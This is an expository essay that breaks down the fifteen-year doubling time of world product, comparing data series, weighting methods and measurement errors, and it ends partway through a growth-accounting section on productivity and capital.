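# What the Fifteen-Year Doubling Time of the World Economy Reflects

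## The fifteen-year figure and the terms needed to take it apart

The fifteen-year doubling time is an estimate of how long world product normally takes to double in the modern economy. World product is the total value, adjusted for inflation, of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Doubling every fifteen years means growing by about 4.7% a year. The figure goes back to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short message to a mailing list, he wrote that the economy had kept up this pace for about a century. He repeated the figure in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and in a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

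People who forecast AI's effect on the economy need a normal pace to compare against, and doubling time is a convenient measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow" AI takeoff, in which world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling is nearly four times as fast as the normal fifteen-year one. Google DeepMind's safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites Hanson's growth history to support the view that explosive growth is possible.

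In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) takes growth since 1900 to be about 3% a year, lower than the 4.7% implied by Hanson's fifteen-year doubling time. He asks whether AI could raise growth tenfold, to 30%, which would be only about a sixfold rise from Hanson's rate.

### Doubling times and growth rates

If an economy grows at a steady continuous rate, meaning one that compounds at every instant, its doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate. Official statistics use yearly rates, which compound once a year and are slightly higher for the same growth at ordinary growth rates. The gap widens as the rate rises.

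| Doubling time | Continuous rate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 11.00% | 11.63% |
| 15 years | 4.62% | 4.73% |
| 20 years | 3.47% | 3.53% |
| 30 years | 2.31% | 2.34% |
| 58 years | 1.20% | 1.20% |

Growth rates can be added together, unlike doubling times. If the number of workers grows by 1% a year and output per worker by 2%, total output grows by 3% and doubles in 23 years. That is neither the sum nor the average of the separate doubling times, which are 69 and 35 years. Anyone breaking down the fifteen-year figure should therefore work in continuous growth rates and convert back to years at the end.

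### The data behind the figure

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of world product from two million B.C. to 2000. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who multiplied population estimates by estimates of output per person in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). For the years from 1820, he used Angus Maddison's historical accounts, which are based on purchasing-power parity. This method adds up countries' output at common prices, so it gives poorer economies more weight than market exchange rates would.

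For earlier dates De Long had no accounts, so he inferred income per person from population growth. He used the relation that held between 1820 and the Second World War, when each additional $1,165 of income per person went with one more percentage point of yearly population growth. Hanson then replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones that rest partly on genetic evidence. The hunting and farming parts of the series are therefore close to population estimates expressed in another unit. The series uses measured output only for the last two centuries, and 16 of De Long's dates fall between 1900 and 2000.

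The modern figure depends a good deal on an adjustment for new kinds of goods. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices and leaves out the benefit of having these goods to buy. De Long judged that about three-quarters of world spending goes to commodities that did not exist in 1800, so, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, he credited output per person with an additional fourfold rise since then. Hanson used the series with this allowance, in which world product rises from $4.1 trillion in 1950 to $41.0 trillion in 2000 (in 1990 dollars), doubling every 15.0 years. De Long's series without the allowance gives a doubling time of 17.7 years for the same period. The allowance therefore adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to measured growth.

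De Long has a point about new goods, but the size of his correction is a guess. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis of the same data, uses the series without the correction. Official growth statistics don't include his fourfold multiplier either. A forecaster who compares an official growth rate with the fifteen-year norm is therefore using two different measures, and will find growth slower than "normal" even if nothing has changed.

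### One history, two fits

Hanson describes history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which world product grows at a roughly constant rate. He combines the modes in two ways. One is a sum of four exponential terms. The other joins three terms with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, whose adjustable parameter sets how abruptly one mode gives way to the next.

| Mode | Sum: doubling time | Sum: dominant from | CES: doubling time | CES: dominant from |
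|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 B.C. | 909 years | 4856 B.C. |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the sum, each term grows at its own fixed rate from the beginning, and the total grows at the average of those rates, weighted by the size of each term. A fast term starts out too small to notice, but it catches up with the others and soon makes up nearly all of the total. From then on the total grows at that term's rate and cannot grow faster. In 1903, when the industry term equaled the 58-year term, the total was doubling about every 24 years. By 2000 the industry term made up nearly all of the total, and the doubling time was close to 15 years.

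A plain sum changes over quickly, but the actual speed-up after 1700 was gradual. A sum of only three terms fits visibly worse than one that includes the 58-year term. Hanson finds that term hard to interpret because it seems only to slow the transition. Roodman (2020) points to an odder implication in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. If the terms have been growing side by side since the start, the dynamics behind the industrial revolution were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at a level too low to measure.

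The CES formula combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

```
(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)
```

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. With a very large, output jumps to whichever mode is bigger. As a approaches zero, the changeover becomes extremely slow, because the total's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates weighted by x^a and y^a, and a small power shrinks the differences between large and small numbers. For the move from farming to industry, Hanson's best fit has a = 0.094. At that value, a new mode a thousand times smaller than the old one already has about a third of the weight, compared with a tenth of one percent in a plain sum.

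So the CES fit can start blending in a very fast industrial mode early and still match the slow acceleration in the record. For 2000, the blend is about 45% industry, growing at 11% a year, and 55% farming, barely growing. That works out to 5% a year, or a doubling in 14 years. Hanson explains the gap between the industrial mode's 6.3-year doubling time and the observed 15 years by arguing that the world was in the middle of a long transition and had not reached the new mode's full speed.

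Hanson's rounded parameters imply the following doubling times for the world economy as a whole.

| Year | Sum of exponentials | CES combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 17 years | 19 years |
| 1975 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 2000 | 15 years | 14 years |
| 2026 | 15 years | 12 years |

The two curves are nearly the same up to 2000, where the data end. They diverge afterward because the sum levels off while the CES combination keeps accelerating toward a doubling time of 6.3 years. The data are good evidence of how fast the economy was growing in the late twentieth century, but much weaker evidence of the rate at which growth would eventually settle, which the 6.3-year figure estimates.

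The sum and the CES version fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7% and the same number of free parameters. Hanson prefers the CES version, but his own check on earlier data favors the sum. With only the estimates up to 1900, the sum predicts a 35-fold rise in world product over the twentieth century, and the CES version predicts a 22-fold rise. The series shows a 37-fold rise.

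Growth since 2000 also fits the sum better than the CES combination. The sum's parameters imply that world product should have grown 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2019, while the CES combination implies 2.7-fold. Roodman finds that it doubled. If new goods kept adding 0.7 points a year, the comparable rise would be about 2.3-fold. Growth has not picked up since. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development expects 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for 2027, according to CFi.CN's *经合组织预测AI热潮将驱动全球经济明年加速* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. At those rates, world product would double in 21 or 22 years. Fifteen years is a fair summary of the second half of the twentieth century, on a series with a generous allowance for new goods, but a poor estimate of a constant doubling time for the industrial age.

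### What the figure lumps together

World product grows when there are more workers and when each of them produces more. Output per worker is world product divided by the number of workers, so the growth rates of the workforce and of output per worker add up to the growth rate of world product.

Part of the rise in output per worker comes from education, and part comes from increases in machinery, buildings and equipment per worker, which economists call capital deepening. Growth accounting divides output growth into the parts due to labor, capital and education, and a remainder, which is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Better technology raises TFP, but so does moving farm workers into more productive factory jobs, as does any growth in capital or skill that the statisticians missed. The most common mistake in growth accounting is to treat the remainder as a direct measure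 of technology.

Countries also grow for different reasons. A frontier economy is near the highest productivity yet reached, so its growth per person must come largely from new ideas. The usual example is the United States, where Roodman puts growth per person at 1.7% a year since 1820. A follower economy is well below the frontier and can adopt methods that already exist. Catch-up is the part of a follower's growth that exceeds the frontier's rate, and it fades as the gap closes, as it did in Japan.

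This distinction explains why forecasters describe similar growth rates so differently. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) note that doubling in fifteen years means growing by 4.7% a year. They already call growth of 4–5% "massive" for advanced economies, which now grow by about 2%. Hanson treats 4.7% as the world's ordinary pace. The world total includes the followers' catch-up and their faster-growing populations, and Hanson's series also includes the allowance for new goods.

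The last component is institutionalized research, which is research done as a paid occupation in firms, universities and government laboratories. Most of it appears in the statistics as research and development. Research effort is the number of people doing it, adjusted for skill where the source does so, and research intensity is their share of the workforce. If the workforce doubles while research intensity stays the same, research effort doubles.

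The difference matters because, in semi-endogenous growth theory, new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth per person needs a steadily growing number of researchers. A speaker in a discussion that the research group Epoch AI published says that much thinking about AI and growth rests on one such model, named after the economist Charles Jones. In that model, a shortage of research input holds technology back, and AI systems that did research would remove the shortage. The effect on growth would depend on how much of today's growth comes from organized research. Hanson conjectured that scientific publishing might set the pace of the industrial mode, but he also wrote in IEEE Spectrum that most small improvements come from builders and users, outside research labs.

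### The order of the calculation

Each step takes the growth rate left over from the one before and splits it.

1. Measure how fast world product has doubled, over a stated period and with a stated way of adding up countries. The new-goods allowance has already shown that choices at this stage can move the answer by nearly three years.
2. Subtract the contributions of labor, capital and education, which leaves TFP growth.
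3. Separate the followers' catch-up from growth at the frontier.
4. Estimate how much of the frontier's growth is due to institutionalized research. There are two ways to do this, one from research spending and its returns and the other from a model of how ideas are produced, and they need not agree.
5. Trace how much of the followers' growth goes back to research done abroad. A factory that adopts a foreign method is catching up, but somebody may have developed that method in a laboratory.
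6. Add the pieces to get research's share of world growth, taking care to count research that spread abroad only once.
7. Choose the baseline for judging acceleration by AI. Faster research, faster catch-up and a burst of investment in data centers could all raise the growth of world product, and each calls for comparison with its own past rate.

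## Measuring how fast the world economy doubles

Measuring the doubling time means choosing a data series, a way of combining countries' output, a period, and a way of averaging growth over that period. Some of these choices hardly matter, but others change the answer by seven or eight years, about half of the fifteen-year figure.

### The data series

There are few alternatives to Angus Maddison's estimates for the years before 1950, and De Long used them from 1820 onward. Maddison had better material for later years. The OECD's *The World Economy*, which combines two of his books, lists three ingredients: population, the growth of output at each country's own constant prices, and purchasing-power converters. World growth in such a series is an average of growth rates from national statistics, weighted using the converters.

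Economists at the University of Groningen continue Maddison's work. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries and runs to 2022. The same center publishes the Penn World Table, which starts in 1950 and includes the data on capital and workers needed for the next step of the calculation. Its newest edition, announced in *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025), covers 185 countries through 2023 and uses new price comparisons for 2021.

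Both databases include some series for comparing how rich countries are in a given year and others for following growth over time. A doubling time should be calculated from the second kind, the series at constant national prices. Maddison took one modern comparison of income levels and projected it backward with each country's growth rates. *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) adds historical comparisons, because newer estimates of relative income often differ markedly from his projections. This improves the income levels, but growth in the resulting series may not match growth in the national accounts. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares the biases of three such benchmarks.

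The usual sources for recent years are the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and The Conference Board, a business research group. All three publish forecasts along with past data. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) uses data for 197 economies.

The choice of countries can affect the measured doubling time more than the choice of database. Bosworth and Collins's *The Empirics of Growth* gives world growth by decade from 1960 to 2000 for 84 countries that produce 95% of world output. The largest groups missing are Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where output collapsed in the 1990s. In Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), which includes them, world output grows by 3.01% a year from 1973 to 1998 and doubles in 23 years. Over the same period, the share of world output from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. The rest of the world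 grew by about 3.4% a year, which doubles output in 21 years.

### Adding up countries

Statisticians can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity. Poorer countries count for more at purchasing-power parity, because services such as haircuts are cheaper there. When poorer countries grow faster than rich ones, world output therefore grows faster at purchasing-power parity than at market rates.

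The years 2008–17 make a good worked example. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives average growth of 1.3% a year for advanced economies and 5.0% for emerging and developing ones. It puts world growth at 3.3% with purchasing-power weights and 2.4% at market exchange rates. The weights that reproduce those totals are roughly these:

```
Purchasing-power parity:  0.46 × 1.3% + 0.54 × 5.0% = 3.3%
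Market exchange rates:    0.70 × 1.3% + 0.30 × 5.0% = 2.4%
```

At 3.3% growth the world economy doubles in 21 years, and at 2.4% it takes 29. These figures are approximate because the averages for the two groups use purchasing-power weights. The countries, years and national growth rates are the same in both cases, so the exchange rates account for the whole eight-year difference.

The choice of weights mattered much less during the postwar boom. Between 1950 and 1973, every region in Maddison's table except Japan grew by 4.0% to 5.3% a year. Because nearly all regions grew at similar rates, changing the weights could not move the world average far. The choice mattered more later, when rich economies slowed and much of Asia did not. The weights therefore have fairly little effect on a boom-era doubling time of about fifteen years, but a recent doubling time is hard to interpret unless its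 author states the weights.

Purchasing-power weights are the right ones for comparison with the fifteen-year figure because Hanson's series uses them from 1820 onward. Headline growth figures do not always use them. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) leads with growth at market exchange rates, 2.5% for 2026, and lists the purchasing-power figure, 2.9%, among the memorandum items. The world economy would double in 28 years at the first rate and in 24 at the second. The IMF leads with purchasing-power weights, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two institutions.

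Bosworth and Collins also use weights that go out of date. They give each region its average share of output over 1960–2000, so China counts as 6% of the world in every decade. China grew by 10.1% a year in the 1990s, when its share was well above that average. If its weight had been 10%, their figure for world growth in that decade would rise from 3.3% to 3.6%, and the doubling time would fall from 21 years to 20. Leaving out the former Soviet bloc causes an error in the opposite direction, so their figure for the 1990s may be closer to the truth than either error alone would suggest.

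### The period and the averaging

Over a short period, the choice of first and last years can greatly change the measured doubling time. The IMF's yearly figures show world output falling by 2.7% in 2020 and rising by 6.7% in 2021. Growth averaged 2.9% a year from 2019 to 2025, which would double output in 24 years, but 4.1% a year from 2020 to 2025, which would double it in 17. The second calculation starts at the bottom of the pandemic recession, so it counts the recovery as normal growth. A fair measurement starts and ends at similar points in the business cycle, or covers enough years that the endpoints have little effect.

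Gaps between periods cause a related problem. The Conference Board's *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025) reports averages for 2000–07 and 2011–19, leaving out the three years around the financial crisis. Combining these two averages into a figure for the century so far omits its worst stretch before the pandemic.

There are two common ways to summarize growth over a period. Endpoint growth, which Maddison reports, is the constant rate that would take output from its first value to its last. The Conference Board instead takes the plain average of the yearly rates. The plain average is always at least as high, because a fall followed by an equal percentage rise does not bring output back to where it started. For 2020 and 2021, the yearly rates average 2.0%, but output grew by only 1.9% a year. Over longer periods the difference almost disappears. From 2017 to 2025 the plain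 average is 3.06% and the endpoint rate is 3.03%, and both give a doubling time of 23 years. Endpoint growth is still the better choice, because doubling time depends on where output ends up.

A worse mistake is to compute growth from published dollar totals without removing inflation. The IMF values world output at $87.2 trillion in 2018 and $118.2 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, but these totals are in current dollars, and much of the rise is higher prices. They imply a doubling every 16 years, which appears to confirm Hanson's estimate only because inflation is included. The same mistake with purchasing-power totals gives a doubling time of under 11 years. Real growth over those seven years implies a doubling time of about 24 years.

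### Growth since 1870

The table below lists the main estimates. Its doubling times treat each rate as annual and assume that growth continues at that rate. Most of the sources round growth to a tenth of a percentage point, which at 3% leaves the doubling time uncertain by about five months either way, so whole years are precise enough.

| Period | Source | Weights | Growth per year | Doubling time |
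|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | Maddison | Purchasing power | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–50 | Maddison | Purchasing power | 1.9% | 38 years |
| 1950–73 | Maddison | Purchasing power | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–98 | Maddison | Purchasing power | 3.0% | 23 years |
| 1960–70 | Bosworth and Collins | Purchasing power | 5.1% | 14 years |
| 1970–80 | Bosworth and Collins | Purchasing power | 3.9% | 18 years |
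| 1980–90 | Bosworth and Collins | Purchasing power | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 1990–2000 | Bosworth and Collins | Purchasing power | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 2000–07 | The Conference Board | Purchasing power | 4.1% | 17 years |
| 2011–19 | The Conference Board | Purchasing power | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 2008–17 | IMF | Purchasing power | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 2008–17 | IMF | Market rates | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 2017–25 | IMF, compounded | Purchasing power | 3.0% | 23 years |
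| 2025, early forecast | The Conference Board | Purchasing power | 3.0% | 23 years |
| 2025, estimate | World Bank | Purchasing power | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 2025, estimate | World Bank | Market rates | 2.9% | 24 years |
| 2026, forecast | World Bank | Purchasing power | 2.9% | 24 years |
| 2026, forecast | World Bank | Market rates | 2.5% | 28 years |

A doubling time of fifteen years fits the postwar boom well. Maddison's growth rate for 1950–73 gives 14.5 years, and Bosworth and Collins get about the same for the 1960s with different data. The only other period in the table within two years of fifteen is 2000–07, at 17. Over the longer period 1950–98, growth falls to 3.9% and the doubling time rises to 18 years, close to the 17.7 years in De Long's series without his allowance for new goods.

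Maddison's growth rates for world output from 1913 to 1998 compound to 3.0% a year, or a doubling every 23 years. That is slower than the fifteen-year pace that Hanson wrote in 1998 had held for about a century, because two world wars and the Depression offset much of the postwar boom. Output grew at the same 3.0% pace in 2017–25, which is slow compared with the 1960s but ordinary for the twentieth century as a whole. This matters when choosing a baseline for AI forecasts.

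The latest figures are a weak guide to the long-run pace of growth because 2026 is not a normal year. In October the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates the economy would double in 23 and 20 years. The IMF says a boom in AI investment is offsetting damage from higher oil and gas prices. The World Bank (2026) blames the conflict in the Middle East for what it expects to be the slowest growth since the start of the pandemic. It expects growth at purchasing power parity to recover to 3.4% in 2027, a rate that would double the economy in 21 years.

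But growth had slowed before the war. Even in January, when the World Bank expected somewhat faster growth for 2026, its forecasts put the 2020s on track to be the weakest decade for global growth since the 1960s, as Freight News' *Global economy to grow 2.6% in 2026* reported. The IMF's April projections put world growth at 3.1% in 2031, long after the immediate shock should have passed. So with purchasing-power weights, a reasonable range for recent and expected doubling times is 20 to 24 years, with 23 as a single estimate.

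Growth forecasts for a single year are not very reliable. The Conference Board's tables, published in September 2025, used an April forecast of 3.0% growth for that year. The Conference Board's *Global Growth to Soften in 2026 But Improve in 2027* later raised it to 3.1%, and the IMF now puts growth in 2025 at 3.5%. Going from 3.0% to 3.5% cuts the doubling time from 23 years to 20 within about eighteen months, though the world economy's long-run growth need not have changed.

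### Errors in the output data

All of these series have weaknesses that no choice of weights or dates can fix. Some of these weaknesses make measured growth too low, so that the economy doubles faster than the statistics show, while others make it too high.

| Source of error | Measured growth | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Missed improvements in quality | Too low | Too long |
| New goods | Too low | Too long |
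| Free goods that spread or replace paid ones | Too low | Too long |
| Unpaid work that moves into the market | Too high | Too short |
| Inflated official growth figures | Too high | Too short |

Changes in quality make real growth hard to measure because statisticians calculate it by subtracting price increases from the growth in spending. Suppose a new refrigerator costs 10% more than the old model and is also 10% better. If the price index records the whole increase as inflation, measured output doesn't include the improvement. Statistical agencies try to correct for this. They may sometimes correct too much, but the usual worry is that they miss part of the gain, especially in services such as medicine.

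New goods, for which De Long made his fourfold allowance, are even harder to account for, because a price index needs a good's price in both of the years it compares. The first drug to cure a disease has no earlier price, and it usually enters the index some time after its launch, too late for the index to capture the benefit of its arrival.

Free goods have no price in either year. When people stop buying road atlases and use free maps on their phones, atlas sales drop out of GDP and nothing of similar size replaces them, so measured output falls even though people are better off. This error affects measured growth only while the value of free goods is rising relative to everything else, so uncounted benefits that were large but a steady share of the economy would not change the doubling time.

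Leaving out unpaid work, by contrast, makes GDP growth look too fast. GDP excludes the cooking, cleaning and child care that people do for their own families, but counts the same tasks when somebody is paid for them. A parent who takes a job and hires a child-minder adds two incomes to GDP, although the child care is not new. Suppose unpaid work starts out worth 30% of market output and stays flat while market output doubles over 20 years. The combined total then grows by only 77%, and at that rate would take 24 years to double. The numbers are invented, but the bias runs in this direction whenever paid work displaces work at home.

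### Official figures from China and the Soviet Union

China's growth statistics affect the world total more than any other country's because China is so large and has grown so fast. Bosworth and Collins keep China apart from the rest of East Asia partly because of doubts about its figures, and they cite several researchers who argue that the data overstate its growth. The Penn World Table has offered two series for China, one at official growth rates and one at modified rates, so two economists can both cite it and get different world growth rates. The Quality of Government Institute explains the two series in notes to its own dataset, which uses the official one.

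With purchasing-power weights, China now makes up about a fifth of the world economy. If its true growth were one percentage point below the official rate, world growth in 2026 would be 2.9% instead of the IMF's 3.1%, and the doubling time would be 24 years instead of 23. In the 1990s, at the 6% weight that Bosworth and Collins use, the same error would have changed the doubling time by only about five months.

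Errors in Soviet statistics mainly affect the boom from 1950 to 1973. Planners rewarded factories for meeting output targets, which gave managers a reason to overstate their output, and official price indexes missed much of the inflation hidden in supposedly new products. In Maddison's figures, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union made up about 13% of the world economy in those years and grew by 4.8% a year. Taking a full percentage point off that rate would lengthen the world's doubling time from 14.5 years to 14.8. If part of Soviet output before 1990 consisted of goods that nobody wanted, the later collapse was a smaller loss than the statistics show, and growth in the 1990s was a little better than measured.

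World Bank economists exclude Venezuela from the world total because reliable data are lacking. The IMF includes it, and estimates that the Venezuelan economy shrank by 28% in 2019 and 30% in 2020. Excluding a collapsing economy makes world growth look slightly higher, but Venezuela is too small to change the doubling time noticeably.

### Can measurement error bring back fifteen years?

A fifteen-year doubling requires growth of 4.7% a year, so at the IMF's 3.1% for 2026, uncounted gains would need to add 1.6 points every year. The statistics may now miss more than they used to, perhaps because so much of what people value is digital and free. But De Long's allowance for uncounted gains, already a generous guess, is 0.7 points. Adding that to the IMF's figure gives a doubling time of 19 years.

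The boom also brought new goods, such as jet travel, antibiotics and television. Adding the same 0.7 points to annual growth for 1950–73 shortens the doubling time for those years from 14.5 years to about 13, and the slowdown since then remains. To explain the whole drop in growth from 4.9% to 3.1%, the figures would have to understate annual growth by about 1.8 points more today than they did during the boom. Inflated Soviet figures could explain only about a tenth of a point of the drop, even if they overstated growth in the whole region by a full point, and inflated Chinese figures would mean the true slowdown was larger.

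## Separating labor, capital and productivity

Labor is the easiest part of world growth to remove, because counting workers is simpler than valuing machines or ideas. Removing the growth in the number of workers leaves growth in output per worker.

### Population, workers and hours

The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950. By 2024 it had 8.2 billion, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Population therefore grew by an average of 1.6% a year. If output per person had stayed constant, this growth would have doubled world product about every 43 years.

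World population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, according to the statistics site Our World in Data. It had fallen to roughly 1.2% by the start of the 2000s and to 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which uses UN figures. Population would double in 30 years at the 1963 rate and in 87 years at the latest rate, but the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

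A fall in births takes fifteen to twenty years to reach the workforce. Until then, it raises output per person because each adult has fewer children to support. Economists call this gain the demographic dividend. The United Nations expects the population aged 20 to 64 to grow faster than the total population in around 100 countries between now and 2054, but nearly every country whose population has already peaked has used up its dividend.

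Population and the workforce can grow at different rates. Collins and Bosworth (1996), in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, found that in 88 countries taken together, the labor force grew by 2.1% a year from 1960 to 1994 and population by 2.0%. In South Korea, however, the labor force grew by 2.6% a year and population by only 1.7%. Anyone who measured Korean productivity by output per person would mistake almost a percentage point of annual growth, which came from a rising share of people in the workforce, for better ways of producing things.

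Whether labor is measured in workers or hours matters most in a crisis. World employment fell by 1.9% in 2020 but total hours fell by 5.9%, according to The Conference Board's *Total Economy Database™*, because many people kept their jobs but worked less. As a result, output per worker fell by 1.0% that year while output per hour rose by 3.3%. The choice matters much less over longer periods. The Conference Board estimates that from 2011 to 2019 output per worker grew by 2.2% a year and output per hour by 2.4%. Hours are the better measure, but Bosworth and Collins had no comprehensive figures for them, so they used the labor force, which includes the unemployed.

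In the 84 countries, output grew by 4.0% a year from 1960 to 2000, and output per worker grew by 2.3%. Growth in the number of workers accounted for the other 1.7 points, over two fifths of the total. At these rates, output doubled about every 17 years and output per worker about every 30 years.

The 1.7% is an average that weights countries by their output, so an additional American worker counts for more than an additional Indian one. The unweighted headcount grew faster, by the 2.1% a year that Collins and Bosworth report for a similar sample, because the labor force grew fastest in poorer countries. Subtracting headcount growth from output growth would leave only 1.9% a year for output per worker, a doubling every 36 years. Output weights suit growth accounting better because they value workers by what they produce. A forecaster who combines output growth from one source with a headcount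 from another will get a lower figure for productivity growth and may not realize that the weighting explains the difference.

Labor's contribution to growth has shrunk since then. According to The Conference Board's figures, rising output per hour accounted for an average of 72% of world growth in the two decades before the pandemic, and additional hours worked accounted for the remaining 28%.

### The growth-accounting equation

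To split up output per worker, economists start with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from given inputs. Bosworth and Collins use this one:

```
Y = A × K^α × (L × H)^(1 – α)
```

Y is output, K is the stock of machinery, buildings and equipment, L is the number of workers, and H is the average skill that education gives them. A is total factor productivity. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and skilled labor doubles output.

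Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the change in a logarithm is a continuous growth rate. With g standing for growth, the formula becomes:

```
g(Y) = α × g(K) + (1 – α) × [g(L) + g(H)] + g(A)
```

Subtracting g(L) from both sides gives growth in output per worker:

```
g(Y/L) = α × g(K/L) + (1 – α) × g(H) + g(A)
```

Statistics on output, investment, workers and schooling supply most of the terms. Economists take α from capital's share of income. In a competitive market, owners of capital earn on each unit what an additional unit would add to output, and with this production function their total earnings equal the fraction α of output. Economists can find the remaining term, g(A), only by subtraction.

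Bosworth and Collins set α at 0.35 for every country. They calculate each year's capital stock by adding that year's investment to what remains of the previous year's stock after 5% depreciation. They assume that each year of school makes a worker 7% more productive, which is near the low end of estimates from wage studies. A worker with twelve years of school therefore counts as 2.25 workers with no schooling (1.07^12).

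Their results imply that capital per worker grew by about 2.9% a year and average skill by about 0.5%. The skill figure corresponds to nearly three more years of school for the average worker over the four decades. With those rates the calculation is short:

```
Capital per worker:  0.35 × 2.9% = 1.0 points
Education:           0.65 × 0.5% = 0.3 points
TFP:                 2.3 – 1.0 – 0.3 = 1.0 points
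```

Bosworth and Collins report 0.9 points for TFP, and the difference is due to rounding. By their figure, TFP accounted for about 39% of the growth in output per worker.

### How the sources of growth have changed

One decade was exceptional, which the four-decade average does not show. The table gives contributions to world growth in percentage points a year. Growth in the number of workers is calculated as growth in output minus growth in output per worker. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

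| Period | Output growth | Workers | Capital per worker | Education | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 1970–80 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1980–90 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1960–2000 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In the 1960s, when world product was doubling every 14 years, TFP growth was more than twice as fast as in any later decade. In the 1970s, TFP growth nearly disappeared, while the workforce grew faster than in the 1960s as baby boomers took jobs, so slower population growth does not explain the slowdown. A fifteen-year doubling time therefore partly reflected unusually fast productivity growth, which had ended long before Hanson proposed the figure.

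The Conference Board's *Total Economy Database 2025* (2025) continues the accounts for 131 countries, but it reports the contribution of all capital, not just capital per worker. The 1.7 points that Bosworth and Collins credit to labor include the effect of giving new workers as much capital as existing workers have. To make their figures comparable with the database's, 35% of those 1.7 points has to move from labor to capital, which lowers labor's contribution to 1.1 points and raises capital's from 1.0 to 1.6.

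| Contribution, in points a year | Bosworth and Collins, 1960–2000 | The Conference Board, 2000–07 | The Conference Board, 2011–19 | The Conference Board, 2024 | The Conference Board, 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Education or labor quality | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Capital | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
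| Output growth | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Capital accounts for about 40% of growth in the first column and 59% to 76% in the others. Most of that contribution comes from ordinary machinery and buildings. Computers and other information technology added 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in 2000–07 and 0.4 points in 2011–19.

Part of the jump in capital's contribution comes from the weights. The Conference Board uses estimates of labor's share of income, which differ between countries. In India, hours grew by 4.1% in 2024 and contributed 2.1 points to growth, so labor and capital must each have a weight of about 0.5. Bosworth and Collins give capital a weight of 0.35 in every country, including India. They distrust the high capital shares in many poorer countries' national accounts, because those accounts often count all of a self-employed farmer's income as a return on property.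 Raising capital's weight to 0.5 throughout their world accounts would cut TFP growth from 0.9 points to about 0.5.

That makes it risky to compare TFP growth across the two sources. The fall in TFP growth from 0.8 points in 2000–07 to 0.1 in 2011–19 is more informative, since both figures come from the same accounts. Output growth slowed by 0.8 points between those periods, and slower TFP growth accounts for nearly all of that.

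Single years are a poor guide to TFP growth, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of a recovery. In The Conference Board's accounts, world TFP fell by 1.9% in 2020, rose by 2.0% in 2021, fell by 0.3% in 2022 and rose by 0.1% in 2023. Average growth for 2020–25 is 0.2%. The 2025 figure also relies on a forecast of output growth half a percentage point below the IMF's latest estimate. If the IMF's estimate is right and labor and capital grew as forecast, TFP growth in 2025 would be half a point higher, nearly double the current figure.

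### Crediting productivity with the investment it induces

Suppose somebody invents a better loom. Factories that adopt it make more cloth from the same inputs, which is a rise in TFP. They also become more profitable, so their owners build more of them. Growth accounting counts the new factories as capital, even though nobody would have built them without the invention.

Some economists therefore credit productivity for this induced investment. Bosworth and Collins quote Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare, who argue that capital growth caused by rising productivity "should be attributed to productivity." Economists usually do this by measuring capital relative to output instead of per worker. Capital then counts as a separate contribution only if it grows faster than output, raising the capital-output ratio, K/Y.

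The new equation follows from the old one. Growth in capital per worker equals growth in the capital-output ratio plus growth in output per worker:

```
g(K/L) = g(K/Y) + g(Y/L)
```

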